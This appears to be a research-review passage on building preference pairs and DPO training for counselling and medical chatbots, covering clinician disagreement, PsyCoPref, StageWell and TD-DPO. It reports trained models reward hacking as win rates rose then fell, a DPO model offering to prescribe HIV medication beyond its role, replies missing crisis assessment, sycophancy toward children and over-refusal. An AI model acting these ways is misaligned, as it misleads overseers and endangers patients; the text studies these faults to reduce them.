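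The team can use **soft labels**, which record the share of votes for each reply instead of a single winner. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) counts a tie as half a vote for each side, so three votes for reply A, one for reply B and one tie make a label of 70% for A. The team can use this number as p in the loss above. If there are no ties, it can get the same average loss by entering the pair in an ordinary DPO dataset once for each vote, with the reply that voter chose marked as preferred.

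*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) reports that one way of using soft labels consistently improved DPO and IPO. The labels in those experiments came from language models, so it is less certain how well the method works with clinicians' votes.

Soft labels need several votes on every pair, which is expensive when the raters are clinicians. Small panels also give crude estimates. A 3–0 vote still produces a label of 100% and an infinite ideal difference. Adding one imaginary vote to each side would lower the label to 80% and the ideal difference to 13.9.

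Asking one rater how strongly they prefer a reply is a cheaper but poor substitute for asking several raters. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) used a general preference dataset to test whether some annotators' judgements predicted another annotator's choice. Strong preferences predicted that choice only 3.65 percentage points better than weak ones.

A bigger problem is that soft labels treat all disagreements alike. If two out of three clinicians slightly prefer a warmer reply, a label of 67% is reasonable. But if two call a reply best practice and the third considers it highly dangerous, the label might also be 67%, and training would push the policy towards that reply. The team should find out why the third clinician considers it dangerous before using the pair.

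**Dropping disputed pairs** is easy and removes some plain mistakes. But if clinicians disagree most about suicide and psychosis, it also removes the examples where the model most needs guidance. The remaining data would look more consistent, but the model's behaviour on those subjects would depend more on what it learned before DPO. It is better to set these pairs aside for discussion and keep some for testing. Jafari and colleagues suggest that strong disagreement should also lead to more cautious behaviour or human review once a system is in use.

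One option is to train a separate model for each clinical outlook. Jafari and colleagues propose that experts state their outlook before they start, so that a team can keep each group's ratings separate. A crisis line could then train its model on ratings from clinicians whose outlook suits crisis work. Choosing a suitable outlook is much harder for a general assistant, which cannot know whether the next user is curious about coping strategies or in immediate danger. Separate models also divide scarce data, so a team with 900 expert judgements and three outlooks would have only about 300 for each model.

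**Some disagreements need an explicit policy decision** from someone with the authority to settle them. One example is whether a chatbot must always say that it is an AI. Frequent reminders might drive away people who have no other source of help, while too few might lead others to rely on the chatbot too heavily. Jafari and colleagues point out that averaging the ratings is also a policy choice, though nobody has explicitly made it. The people who decide should hear from patients as well as clinicians, publish the rule and record the objections to it. Raters can then judge whether a reply follows the rule, even if they would have chosen a different rule.

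## Building preference pairs from model-written replies

Consulting clinicians is slow and expensive even when they agree, so many teams give most of the work to language models. Some models write the replies, another model scores them, and experts check a sample. In *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025) built PsyCoPref this way, a dataset of more than 36,000 preference pairs for counselling.

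### From client messages to pairs

The team gathered client messages from seven public sources, including the partly synthetic MentalChat16K. It removed duplicates and messages shorter than 100 characters or longer than 1,000, which left 26,483 messages averaging 366 characters. The lower limit excludes short remarks such as "I can't do this any more", which can matter a great deal in a crisis.

For each message, the team picked four models at random from a pool of 20 and asked each to reply as a psychotherapist. The pool ranged from open models with 3 billion parameters to commercial ones such as GPT-4o, so the replies varied in quality without anyone writing bad ones deliberately.

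GPT-4o then scored every reply from 1 to 5 on seven principles, which the team had developed with experts in social work and psychiatry:

- **Empathy:** acknowledges and validates the client's feelings.
- **Relevance:** fits the client's particular situation.
- **Clarity:** is concise, well organised and free of jargon.
- **Avoiding harm:** contains nothing that could harm, distress or trigger the client.
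- **Self-exploration:** encourages the client to reflect.
- **Autonomy:** supports the client's confidence and control over decisions.
- **Stage of change:** suits how ready the client is to change.

This produced about 740,000 scores, far more than a panel of clinicians could provide. Each reply's overall score was the average of its seven scores.

The team set aside 3,291 messages for testing. The four replies to each message form six pairs, so the other 23,192 messages gave about 139,000 pairs. The team kept the 34,329 pairs in which the overall scores differed by at least one point. For testing, it paired only the best and worst replies to each message and applied the same one-point minimum, which left 2,324 pairs.

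### What the average hides

The one-point rule can exclude a pair even when one reply is much more harmful than the other. For two averages of seven scores to differ by one point, their totals must differ by seven, and a single principle can contribute at most four. Suppose one reply gets 5 for avoiding harm, the other gets 1, and they score the same on everything else. Their averages differ by only 0.57, so the pair doesn't enter the dataset.

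Harmful replies often have other faults, such as a cold tone, so some pairs that differ in safety will pass the filter. But the policy may then learn to avoid those faults rather than the harm.

As with Badawi and colleagues' scores, averaging can rank a harmful reply first. A reply that scored 1 for avoiding harm and 5 for everything else would average 1.14 points more than one that scored 5 for avoiding harm and 3 for everything else. The pair would enter the dataset with the harmful reply marked as chosen, though this may have happened rarely or never.

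A reply can also get full marks without dealing with danger, because none of the principles covers whether it identifies a risk, asks about suicide or directs the client to other help. A judge might even mark down a reply for asking directly about suicide, since the question could distress the client.

### Two therapists check 200 pairs

The team hired two professional psychotherapists through Upwork, a freelancing website, to compare the replies in 200 randomly chosen pairs. The therapists agreed with each other on 174 pairs (87%). One agreed with the PsyCoPref label on 184 pairs and the other on 170, an average of 88.5%. If the replies appeared in random order, the therapists' kappa would be a respectable 0.74.

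These totals imply that both therapists accepted the label on 164 pairs, disagreed on 26, and rejected it on 10 (5%). If that share held across the whole training set, both would reject the label on about 1,700 pairs. With a sample of 200, the true share could plausibly be between 2% and 9%.

The therapists agreed much more often than the clinicians in Beikzadeh and colleagues' study, whose preferences matched about 65% of the time. Easier pairs probably explain much of the difference, because the team had already discarded the three quarters of possible training pairs with the closest scores. The 88.5% therefore applies to pairs with clearly different GPT-4o scores, and the therapists did not check the scores for the rest.

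Each therapist received $1,500, or about $60 an hour. The payment also covered 200 later comparisons and detailed scores for a sample of replies, so each task cost roughly $3. At that rate, having one therapist judge every training pair would cost about $100,000. Most academic teams couldn't afford that, but they could pay therapists to label the few pairs about crises.

### What training on the pairs did

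Zhang and colleagues first trained two open models from Meta, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, with ordinary DPO on the fixed PsyCoPref pairs, setting β to 0.1.

They also tried iterative DPO. In each round, the policy wrote eight replies to each of 6,400 client messages, and a reward model trained on PsyCoPref picked the best and worst.

GPT-4o then compared the trained models' replies to the test messages with its own replies, using the seven principles. The team ran the test once without a length limit and once with instructions to match the length of GPT-4o's replies. These are the win rates against GPT-4o:

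| Model | Before training | After DPO | After iterative DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, no length limit | 28.5% | 58.5% | 69.4% |
| 8B, no length limit | 29.3% | 72.9% | 87.0% |
| 3B, matched length | 15.0% | 37.0% | 46.4% |
| 8B, matched length | 18.5% | 49.3% | 77.0% |

Length accounts for much of the 8B model's lead over GPT-4o. When compared on replies of equal length, the model only matched GPT-4o after ordinary DPO but still had a clear lead after iterative DPO.

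The two therapists also compared replies from the best trained model and GPT-4o, without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model overall, with and without the length limit. The main exception was clarity, where GPT-4o did better without the limit. Their verdict matched GPT-4o's verdict in 82.5% of cases. The therapists' preference is the strongest evidence that the training improved the replies, because it doesn't rely on a model's output.

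On messages about crises and safety, the best model won 83.1% of comparisons at matched length. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of only 65 such messages, so the true win rate could plausibly be between 72% and 90%. Winning is also weak evidence of safety if both replies ignore the risk.

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested the models at several points during a single pass through the data. With fixed pairs, both models' win rates rose and then fell. The results were steadier when the models trained on pairs of their own replies.

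Zhang and colleagues interpret the decline as a sign of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the training signal. The decline is a clear case of over-optimisation. GPT-4o labelled the fixed pairs and judged the results on the same principles, so a change of standards can't explain it. A team using fixed pairs should test its model throughout training and keep the best version. For the main results, Zhang and colleagues held back a tenth of the training data for this purpose.

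Training only on counselling pairs can also make a reward model worse at judging other kinds of reply. The team trained three reward models on 10,000 pairs each and tested them on RewardBench, a general benchmark. The model trained only on PsyCoPref chose the better reply 74.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for one trained on a general dataset. The model trained on an equal mixture of the two datasets scored highest, at 89.6%, with almost no loss in performance on counselling.

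### GPT-4o as both labeller and judge

GPT-4o labelled the pairs and then judged the models trained on them, which could inflate those models' scores. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured this bias by training copies of Mistral 7B on data from GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5, then having both GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 judge the results. The study calculated how far each judge's rating of the model trained on its own data exceeded the average rating from the two judges.

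After SFT on replies written by the judges, the bias was 23.6%, which means that a student with an average win rate of 50% would get a win rate of about 62% from its own teacher and 38% from the other judge. After DPO on pairs that the judges had only labelled, the bias was 5.2%, equivalent to win rates of about 53% and 47%.

A bias of that size could not explain a rise from 29.3% to 87.0%. PsyCoPref may have a somewhat larger bias, because GPT-4o also wrote some of the replies and counselling is more subjective than most of the questions in that experiment. But GPT-4o was comparing the trained models' replies with its own, and models tend to rate their own writing higher. The therapists' preferences suggest that the improvement is real, though its exact size is uncertain.

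Shared blind spots are a more serious concern than favouritism. The PsyCoPref reward models matched GPT-4o's labels on about 98% of test pairs, more than either therapist did on the sample. The test pairs may have been easier, since they paired the best reply with the worst. Still, the reward models appear to have learned GPT-4o's preferences very precisely, and iterative DPO then trains the policy to satisfy them. If GPT-4o misses the absence of a referral, the reward model and the final test will miss it too.

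### A client who fears poisoning

Zhang and colleagues illustrate their results with a comparison they call typical. In it, a client has had emotional problems for years but became much more paranoid over the winter. She feared that people were poisoning her and that her family would kill her. She had panic attacks after drinking from a water fountain, and refused an ice cream sandwich because its wrapper, unlike the others, had no tiny rips. She knows these fears are illogical. She had mostly blamed anxiety but now suspects "something more".

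The winning reply, from the trained model, acknowledges her distress and her courage in describing it. It asks about her other symptoms and offers to look for triggers and work on grounding techniques to reduce her anxiety. GPT-4o's reply is similar but more general.

Neither reply suggests a clinical assessment, and neither asks whether she feels safe with her family, is eating and drinking enough, or has thought about hurting herself or anyone else. This is a serious omission because new and worsening fears of this kind can be an early sign of psychosis and call for prompt assessment.

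The winning reply asks about other symptoms, which is a sensible way to begin an assessment. In a therapy session, the therapist could recommend a doctor a few minutes later, but every exchange in PsyCoPref is a single turn, so the training never rewards a model for following up with that recommendation. The reply also offers techniques for anxiety before anyone has established that anxiety is the problem.

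This comparison comes from the test, but iterative DPO forms its training pairs in a similar way. If none of the policy's eight replies suggests an assessment, choosing the best one cannot teach the policy to suggest one. Somebody has to add the missing advice to a reply, or instruct a model to include it. The original reply can then serve as the rejected one. StageWell and TD-DPO, two other projects, use targeted repairs and minimal edits to keep the difference between the two replies small.

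Zhang and colleagues present the model as a drafting aid and want a therapist to review its replies before clients receive them. The winning reply is reasonable for that use because the therapist could add the referral, but a client using a chatbot alone would have nobody to add it. The team also acknowledges that the weight of each principle should ideally depend on the case. For this client, avoiding danger should count for more than one seventh of the score.

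### Softening doctors' answers

Another way to build a pair is to rewrite a professional's answer. Tsai and Chen (2025), in *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems*, used online medical consultations, in which doctors often reply briefly and without much warmth. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite about 50,000 exchanges so that the patient sounded afraid, anxious, embarrassed, frustrated or distrustful, and the doctor's answer was soothing but kept its medical content. They used the rewritten answer as the chosen reply and the doctor's original as the rejected one.

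Tsai and Chen trained Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, with SFT, DPO and KTO. KTO is related to DPO but uses replies individually labelled good or bad instead of comparing two. A model trained to recognise emotions scored how empathetic, comforting and reassuring the trained models' replies were. The last column is a standard measure of word overlap between a reply and the doctor's original answer.

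| Version | Average emotion score | Word overlap with the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.54 | 12.8 |
| Original model, prompted to respond to emotion | 0.64 | 12.3 |
| SFT | 0.64 | 27.3 |
| DPO | 0.67 | 23.8 |
| KTO | 0.63 | 27.5 |

DPO produced the most comforting replies, but a prompt alone achieved most of that gain. DPO also did worse than SFT and KTO on word overlap with the doctors' answers, which Tsai and Chen treat as a measure of medical knowledge. They suggest that both replies in a pair already contain the knowledge, so comparing them teaches little of it. Another possible explanation is that the doctors' answers were the rejected replies, so DPO trained the model to move away from their wording. Word overlap is also a poor test of accuracy, because a reply could share nearly every word with the doctor's answer and still get the dose wrong.

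One example shows how a model can give comfort in place of good advice. A patient fears HIV after a condom broke during sex, although several tests over the past three months have been negative. The DPO model tells the patient not to worry, says it is proud of them and offers to prescribe antiretroviral medication to reduce the risk. A chatbot can't prescribe anything, and these drugs prevent infection after exposure only if the person starts them within about three days.

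The other models also made mistakes. The SFT model told the same patient that not everyone with HIV will develop HIV. One example from a model this small cannot establish that DPO caused the offer of a prescription, but the training pairs contained nothing to discourage it. The chosen replies imitated doctors, who can prescribe, and differed from the rejected ones mainly in tone. A team that wants a warmer medical chatbot also needs pairs in which the rejected reply is as warm as the chosen one but medically wrong or outside the chatbot's role.

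### Letting the model write both replies

PsyCoPref's fixed pairs and the softened answers mostly use text that the policy did not write. The alternative is to use the policy's own replies for both the chosen and rejected sides. A team can sample the rejected reply from the policy or have someone write one with a known fault. The policy can also produce the chosen reply if its instructions describe the desired behaviour.

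Li and colleagues at Bilibili compared two sources of chosen replies in the safety pairs for their small Index model. In both cases, the rejected reply was the model's ordinary answer to an unsafe request. The chosen reply was either a refusal written by a person or one the model wrote when given a system prompt to refuse.

The team used the model's own refusals instead of human-written ones. The human refusals had high perplexity, meaning that the model assigned their wording a low probability. Training on them made the model refuse too often and forget some of what it had learned. The team gives no figures for this comparison, so the size of these effects is unclear.

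Its example also suggests another explanation. When the user asks how to create a computer virus, the human-written reply apologises, declines to answer and invites another question. The model's own refusal explains why viruses are harmful and suggests ways to protect a computer. The human-written reply would fit almost any question, so a model might learn to use it everywhere. A specific refusal written by a person might have worked just as well.

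In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide the numbers that the Bilibili report lacks. They trained six open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on preference pairs for the same 10,000 safety prompts, changing only the source of the replies and labels. They then tested each model on 100 harmful requests. GPT-4o rated the answers for harm from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share rated 5, averaged across the six models.

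| How the team built the pairs | Most harmful answers, average | Range across the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own replies, ranked by a reward model | 14% | 1–29% |
| Replies from 11 models, ranked by a reward model | 22% | 4–39% |
| Existing pairs with human labels | 26% | 4–41% |
| Replies from six small models, ranked by a reward model | 28% | 3–45% |
| GPT-4o's reply chosen, model's own reply rejected | 54% | 30–66% |
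| Larger model's reply chosen, model's own reply rejected | 55% | 33–69% |
| Reply people chose in an existing dataset, model's own reply rejected | 57% | 31–69% |

Training entirely on the model's own replies gave the safest result for every model. The three worst methods assumed that the outside reply was better without checking it against the model's own, so wrong labels may partly explain their poor results. The fairer comparison is between 14% and the 22–28% for the two pools, because a reward model ranked the replies in each case.

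Wang and colleagues think that replies from different sources are too easy to tell apart. A simple classifier could separate GPT-4o's replies from the model's own almost perfectly. During DPO on those pairs, the loss fell close to zero within a few steps, yet the model remained unsafe. It had apparently learned to recognise GPT-4o's style. The safest models came from pairs that were moderately easy to separate, and very similar replies gave too weak a signal.

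The researchers could not identify the telltale feature. The model they started with gave answers with the most harmful rating to 51% of requests. Matching the average lengths of the chosen and rejected replies lowered that rate only to 49%, while removing odd formatting raised it to 60% and matching relevance to 53%. A clinical team should correct for length, but its data may still contain other shortcuts.

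The ranking also depends on the safety measure. On a cruder measure that looks for stock refusal phrases, models trained on replies from the pool of 11 models did at least as well in every case as models trained on their own replies. The latter apparently avoided harm with fewer stock refusals, which is closer to what counselling needs. But these tests used requests for harmful content, so they do not show whether a model would recognise despair.

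PsyCoPref's results fit this pattern. Its iterative version, which trained on the policy's own replies, did much better than the version trained on fixed pairs from 20 models. The iterative version also received fresh pairs as the policy improved, which may explain part of the gain. If the policy never writes a good reply to someone with paranoid fears, even when instructed to, on-policy pairs won't contain one, and a person or a better model has to supply it.

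### Close pairs and difficult pairs

PsyCoPref's one-point rule excludes pairs with close scores as too unreliable for training. The same rule would remove about half the pairs in two widely used general datasets, according to score distributions in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Researchers still disagree about whether to discard such pairs, partly because they define a hard pair in different ways.

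*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the difficulty of a preference pair by how well a model learns it. Gao, Li and colleagues trained a model with DPO on half of a dataset and calculated its loss on the other half, then repeated this with other splits. A high loss meant that training on the other pairs had not taught the model to favour the chosen reply. A pair can be difficult in this sense even if its two replies have very different scores.

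Training on only the easier half of the data worked much better than using all of it. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of general chat, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 12.5% to 28.9% for a Mistral 7B model and from 15.5% to 25.3% for Llama 3 8B. Longer replies explain some of the gains, which fell to 12.0 and 6.7 percentage points after a correction for length.

Gao and colleagues doubt that wrong labels are the main problem. They reversed the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs, which should have helped if most of those labels were wrong, but it didn't. This test can't rule out disputed labels, though, because reversing a label doesn't resolve an even split among clinicians.

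The researchers argue that difficult pairs exceed a model's capacity. In their experiments with Qwen 2.5 models, training worked best with 64% of the data for a 3B model and 81% for a 14B model. A team should save the difficult pairs, because its next model may be able to learn from them.

MixDPO, proposed by Pang and colleagues, uses close pairs differently. It first applies DPO to pairs with a clear gap in scores, then SFT to the chosen replies from the close pairs. SFT raises the probability of the chosen reply directly, so it avoids likelihood displacement, which the researchers consider a particular risk when the two replies are similar.

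They tested MixDPO against ordinary DPO and Selective DPO, which is Gao and colleagues' method. These are the win rates for Llama 3 8B, with GPT-4.1 as the judge:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 16.8% | 9.4% | 20.4% |
| Selective DPO | 30.4% | 8.9% | 20.5% |
| MixDPO, SFT on gaps below 0.5 | 36.7% | 14.4% | 16.6% |
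| MixDPO, SFT on gaps below 1 | 25.5% | 6.5% | Not reported |
| MixDPO, SFT on gaps below 1.5 | 2.6% | 3.8% | Not reported |

MixDPO did best on AlpacaEval 2, but only when it reserved SFT for the closest pairs. With the widest threshold, it did far worse than ordinary DPO. Even the best version lost ground on Arena-Hard, a set of harder questions. Selective DPO was also unreliable. When Pang and colleagues applied it to a version of Llama 3 8B that already followed instructions well, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 1.1%, compared with 20.3% for ordinary DPO.

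On this evidence, hard pairs can damage DPO, but no single cut-off works for every model and dataset. The experiments also measured general chat, where losing a few subtle distinctions may not matter much. Pang and colleagues cite earlier research in which removing hard pairs made models less trustworthy, and that finding deserves more weight in a clinical project.

In sensitive conversations, a pair of replies with similar average scores may be the most important to train on. Two replies can be equally warm, clear and relevant, and differ only in that one asks about suicide. Their averages across seven scores would be close, so a team should compare scores on each criterion before discarding any pair. It can drop pairs that don't differ on any criterion and keep those that differ on a hard constraint, however similar their averages.

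SFT on the remaining close pairs requires more care because the chosen reply may be only slightly better than a bad one. In the poisoning example, SFT on the winning reply would teach the model to offer grounding techniques and omit the assessment. LLM-jp-4's developers rejected helpfulness pairs whose best reply scored too low. A clinical team needs a similar minimum for safety before it uses any chosen reply for SFT.

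## Training for safety without losing natural language

A model trained on good preference pairs can still write bad replies. It can learn to correct a child's mistake but then repeat its next question over and over, or it can avoid toxic text only because its output no longer makes sense. A safety score doesn't detect either problem, so a team also has to measure the quality of the model's language. Most teams train with SFT and then DPO, partly because the SFT stage helps preserve the model's fluency during DPO.

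### What each stage adds

DPO can widen the gap in likelihood between two replies without making the chosen one likely, so it works best on a model that already writes roughly the right kind of reply. SFT produces such a model. Using it as the reference model then keeps the policy close to suitable language rather than to the original model's output.

In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) compared SFT alone, DPO alone and both together. They trained a "patch" of 50 artificial tokens that goes in front of every prompt, leaving the model's weights unchanged. The good examples came from a safer model and the rejected replies from the unpatched one. They then tested the patches on prompts that tend to draw out toxic text.

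SFT alone kept the text fluent but left it nearly as toxic as before. DPO alone reduced toxicity, but another language model's perplexity on the text rose sharply, which usually means the writing is garbled. SFT followed by DPO gave low toxicity without the sharp rise in perplexity. After SFT had trained the patched model to imitate safe replies, it still favoured them over unsafe ones in only about half of the pairs, no better than chance. This share rose only during DPO.

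Even the combination reduced fluency somewhat. For Llama 3 8B, the share of prompts that drew at least one toxic reply in 25 attempts fell from 98% to 46%, while perplexity rose from 8.0 to 14.4. The safer model that supplied the good examples had a perplexity of 9.5. These models were continuing snippets of text rather than holding conversations, and the team trained only the patch. DPO alone might do less damage to a chat model that already converses well.

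The benefit of DPO also depends on the task. *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine* (Savage, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested two small open models on five measures of clinical work. Three of the measures use F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a model finds more of the right cases and flags fewer wrong ones. Each cell in the table gives the score before training, after SFT and after DPO.

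| Task | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting urinary infections in case descriptions (F1) | 0.63, 0.98, 0.95 | 0.73, 0.97, 0.97 |
| Answering open-ended medical exam questions | 7%, 28%, 36% | 22%, 33%, 40% |
| Summarising discharge notes (1 to 5) | 4.11, 4.21, 4.34 | 3.93, 3.98, 4.08 |
| Choosing whether a doctor or an assistant should answer a patient (F1) | 0.55, 0.58, 0.74 | 0.49, 0.52, 0.66 |
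| Deciding whether a patient's message is urgent (F1) | 0.81, 0.79, 0.91 | 0.88, 0.87, 0.85 |

(The paper also reports Mistral's 0.52 as 0.58.) DPO clearly improved on SFT for exam questions, summaries and choosing who should answer. It did not help with identifying urinary infections, where a case counted only if the description mentioned both white cells in the urine and urinary symptoms.

Savage and colleagues suggest that SFT teaches simple word associations, while DPO can teach more complex patterns because it contrasts good answers with bad ones. But SFT had already brought both models to 0.97 or above on the infection task, so DPO had almost no room to improve them. The summary results are weaker evidence than those from the other tasks, because GPT-4 both wrote the chosen examples and graded the results.

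The urgency task is the closest of these to recognising a crisis, and DPO helped Llama but not Mistral on it. None of the tasks required a conversation, so the study cannot show whether DPO makes a model better at talking to a distressed patient. DPO took two to four times as much computing time as SFT, but still less than three hours on one processor for 1,000 training steps.

### StageWell: repairing one defect at a time

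In *StageWell*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) applied both stages to supportive conversations in Chinese. Their models help school students with everyday troubles such as exams, friendships and family arguments, and are not meant for treatment or crises. A conversation should move through six phases: building trust, clarifying the problem, finding strengths, imagining a better future, planning a small step, and summing up.

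For SFT, the team had language models rewrite existing mental-health dialogues to follow these stages, which produced 12,445 training examples. It then collected flawed replies from the fine-tuned models. A model judge identified what was wrong with each reply, and another model rewrote it to fix one named defect. Each preference pair used the rewrite as the chosen reply and the original as the rejected one, with the same conversation and stage and, as far as possible, the same length.

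This gave 1,849 preference pairs, each assigned to one of five defects:

| Quality to repair | Pairs | Rejected reply | Repaired reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to what the user said | 449 | Guesses that a student who shouted at a classmate had sweaty palms and a tight chest | Keeps to the spilled water, the wet workbook and the staring class |
| Acknowledging feelings | 408 | Tells a student upset by a bad exam to list the wrong answers | Recognises the week of work and the wish to be left alone |
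| Practical advice | 273 | Imagines an eraser quietly speaking to its owner | Suggests touching the eraser for three seconds |
| Maturity | 340 | Recommends touching an earlobe like a pause button | Suggests returning to the task, then deciding whether to respond to gossip |
| Natural Chinese | 379 | Asks whether the student's whole body is loose or tight | Remarks that the student doesn't seem very tense |

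Because the repairs are narrow, a team can see what each pair should teach. The chosen replies average 44 characters and the rejected ones 46, so the model has no obvious way to tell them apart by length. But about 56% of the rejected replies were weak in three respects, and the rewriting model had instructions to fix only one, so many chosen replies may still not be good, even if they are better than the rejected ones.

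The team tested four models on 120 conversations that experts had revised. A model judge checked for critical failures, including invented facts, unsafe advice and acting outside a supporter's role. It also rated the naturalness of the Chinese from 1 to 5. The counts below are calculated from the published failure rates.

| Model | Conversations with a critical failure: before, after SFT, after DPO | Naturalness: before, after SFT, after DPO |
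|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 7, 6, 4 | 3.59, 3.87, 4.14 |
| GLM-4 9B | 4, 4, 5 | 3.36, 3.73, 3.90 |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 17, 5, 4 | 2.52, 3.68, 3.85 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 69, 4, 4 | 1.38, 3.66, 3.80 |
| Average rate or score | 0.202, 0.040, 0.035 | 2.71, 3.73, 3.92 |

Critical failures fell by four fifths after SFT, but Gemma accounts for 65 of the 78 that disappeared. Without Gemma, the average failure rate fell from 0.078 to 0.042 after SFT and 0.036 after DPO. Gemma's original scores were so far below those of the smaller GLM model that its prompt or set-up may have been at fault.

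A better prompt might have prevented some of those failures without any training. *PromptSense* (2026) found that careful prompting made replies in mental-health conversations much more empathetic, while two fine-tuning methods added little. Neither method was standard DPO, and mental health professionals had not yet evaluated the replies, but a team should still compare its trained model with the original model given a careful prompt.

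The total number of conversations with critical failures fell from 19 to 17 out of 480 after DPO, a difference that could easily be chance. GLM had one more failure than before. This result makes sense because the pairs targeted reply quality, and none of the five defects was a critical safety failure. A team that wants DPO to improve safety needs pairs in which the rejected reply is unsafe.

The gain in naturalness is more convincing, because all four models improved after DPO. However, the judge used the same criteria that had guided the repairs, so the models may partly have learned what it scores highly. Wang and colleagues also held back no validation data for DPO, although they chose among saved versions of the models partly by an evaluation score. If that score came from the test conversations, it would slightly inflate the results. The models' replies did become a little more similar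 to the experts' replies after training, which suggests that the improvement was not only in the judge's ratings.

### Measuring natural language

A score for naturalness can combine several qualities that change independently. Teams can measure some of them directly.

**Length** is the easiest to check. In StageWell's training conversations, as in SoulChat, the assistant writes about twice as much per message as the user (52 characters against 24), so a model can learn to talk too much during SFT, before DPO begins. A few very long replies may not show in the average length, so a team should also record how many replies exceed a sensible limit. In PsyCoPref, longer replies accounted for part of the trained models' apparent advantage.

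**Repetition** within a reply has a simple formula:

four-word repetition = 1 − (number of different four-word sequences / total number of four-word sequences)

A reply consisting of "What machine is it?" three times has 12 words and nine four-word sequences. Only four of those sequences are distinct, so the repetition is 56%. A reply that opened with "That sounds really hard" and then said something new would score zero.

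A phrase that opened every reply would soon sound mechanical. To find stock phrases, a team has to compare replies to different users and count repeated openings and sentences. Perplexity does not help much, because familiar phrases are easy for another model to predict. Even a reply that repeats itself endlessly may have low perplexity.

Whether a reply **fits the moment** is a matter of judgement, because a well-written plan for next week may come before the user has explained the problem. StageWell's judge therefore identified the stage of support each reply provided. The stage matched the intended one for 42% of replies before training, 65% after SFT and 66% after DPO, so nearly all of the gain came from SFT.

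A reply can also be warm without being specific. *LLUMI* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that learned from online community feedback and went through two rounds of DPO. On a counselling benchmark, it scored 4.83 for empathy, the second-highest of the models tested, but trailed the much larger Llama 3.3 70B by 0.74 points on specificity.

Human ratings can capture faults that researchers did not think to measure. After using the StageWell system, 28 students gave it an average of 4.07 out of 5 for understanding their problem and 3.71 for helpfulness. They tried only the version trained with DPO, so their ratings cannot show whether DPO made it more natural than SFT alone would have.

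Model judges are cheaper but can miss a gradual decline. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) tracked models through repeated training cycles. In its DPO experiments, sentences were much shorter by the fourth cycle and the style grew repetitive, but a model judge recorded only a limited drop in coherence. Counting characters per sentence showed the change more clearly.

These measures are also a check on safety results. Arif and colleagues trained one patch only to reduce gender bias. When they tried it on toxicity prompts, the share that drew a toxic reply fell from 100% to zero, but the overlap of three-word sequences, a measure of repetition, rose from 0.04 to 0.58. The researchers warn against treating the drop in toxic replies as a real improvement in safety, because the text had deteriorated.

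### TD-DPO: concentrating on the words that matter

The models in *TD-DPO* (Lai, Lai and colleagues, 2026) conduct dialogues with autistic children and follow applied behaviour analysis, a therapy that teaches skills in small steps and rewards correct responses. Ordinary friendliness can be a mistake in this setting. If a child says that apples are blue, the therapist should give neutral feedback, repeat or simplify the question, and offer help if the child needs it, rather than praise the answer or move on.

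The researchers count a reply as sycophantic if it affirms a factual mistake or abandons the question to follow the child's change of subject. They asked GPT-4o to mark the smallest sycophantic part of 503 such replies. The marked part averaged 43% of the text, but standard DPO penalises the whole reply.

To build preference pairs, the team took 500 real dialogue histories and had GPT-4.1 replace the child's last message with either a factual mistake or an evasion. A model already fine-tuned on therapy dialogues then answered. If its answer was sycophantic, it became the rejected reply, and GPT-4.1 edited it as little as possible to produce the chosen one. If the answer was sound, it became the chosen reply, and GPT-4.1 made a similarly small edit to produce a sycophantic, rejected one. An expert in autism intervention removed about 9% of the pairs, which left 912 for training and 182 for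 testing.

The two replies in a minimally edited training pair were still only 37% similar on average, because each was very short. Pairs written without that restriction were 22% similar. Minimally edited pairs raised the share of non-sycophantic replies from 84% to 87% with ordinary DPO, and from 88% to 92% with TD-DPO, the team's method.

TD-DPO changes how the loss counts the rejected reply:

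margin = β × [ log( π(chosen) / π₀(chosen) ) − Σ wₜ × log( π(tokenₜ) / π₀(tokenₜ) ) ]

The sum covers every token in the rejected reply, and each token's probability depends on the conversation and the tokens before it. The weight wₜ is 2 for tokens in the parts that differ from the chosen reply and 0.5 for tokens in the shared parts. Ordinary DPO gives every token a weight of 1.

If the rejected reply is "Yes, well done. What machine is it?" and the chosen one is "Not quite. What machine is it?", only the praise is wrong. TD-DPO penalises each token of the praise four times as heavily as each token of the question.

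These results are for Qwen2.5 7B, with GPT-4.1 judging sycophancy. SimPO does not use a reference model, and CPO adds an SFT term to a preference loss to keep the chosen replies likely.

| Training | Non-sycophantic replies | Average length, tokens | Replies of 30 tokens or more | Four-word repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 26.8 | 33.0% | 0.8% |
| SFT on therapy dialogues | 58% | 9.5 | 2.2% | 1.0% |
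| SFT, then DPO | 87% | 17.8 | 10.4% | 4.1% |
| SFT, then SimPO | 77% | 7.9 | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| SFT, then CPO | 81% | 8.8 | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| SFT, then TD-DPO | 92% | 7.8 | 0.5% | 0.3% |

Fine-tuning the SFT model on the chosen replies alone raised the share of non-sycophantic replies to 68%. DPO training used the same chosen replies plus the rejected ones and reached 87%, so adding the rejected replies made a large difference.

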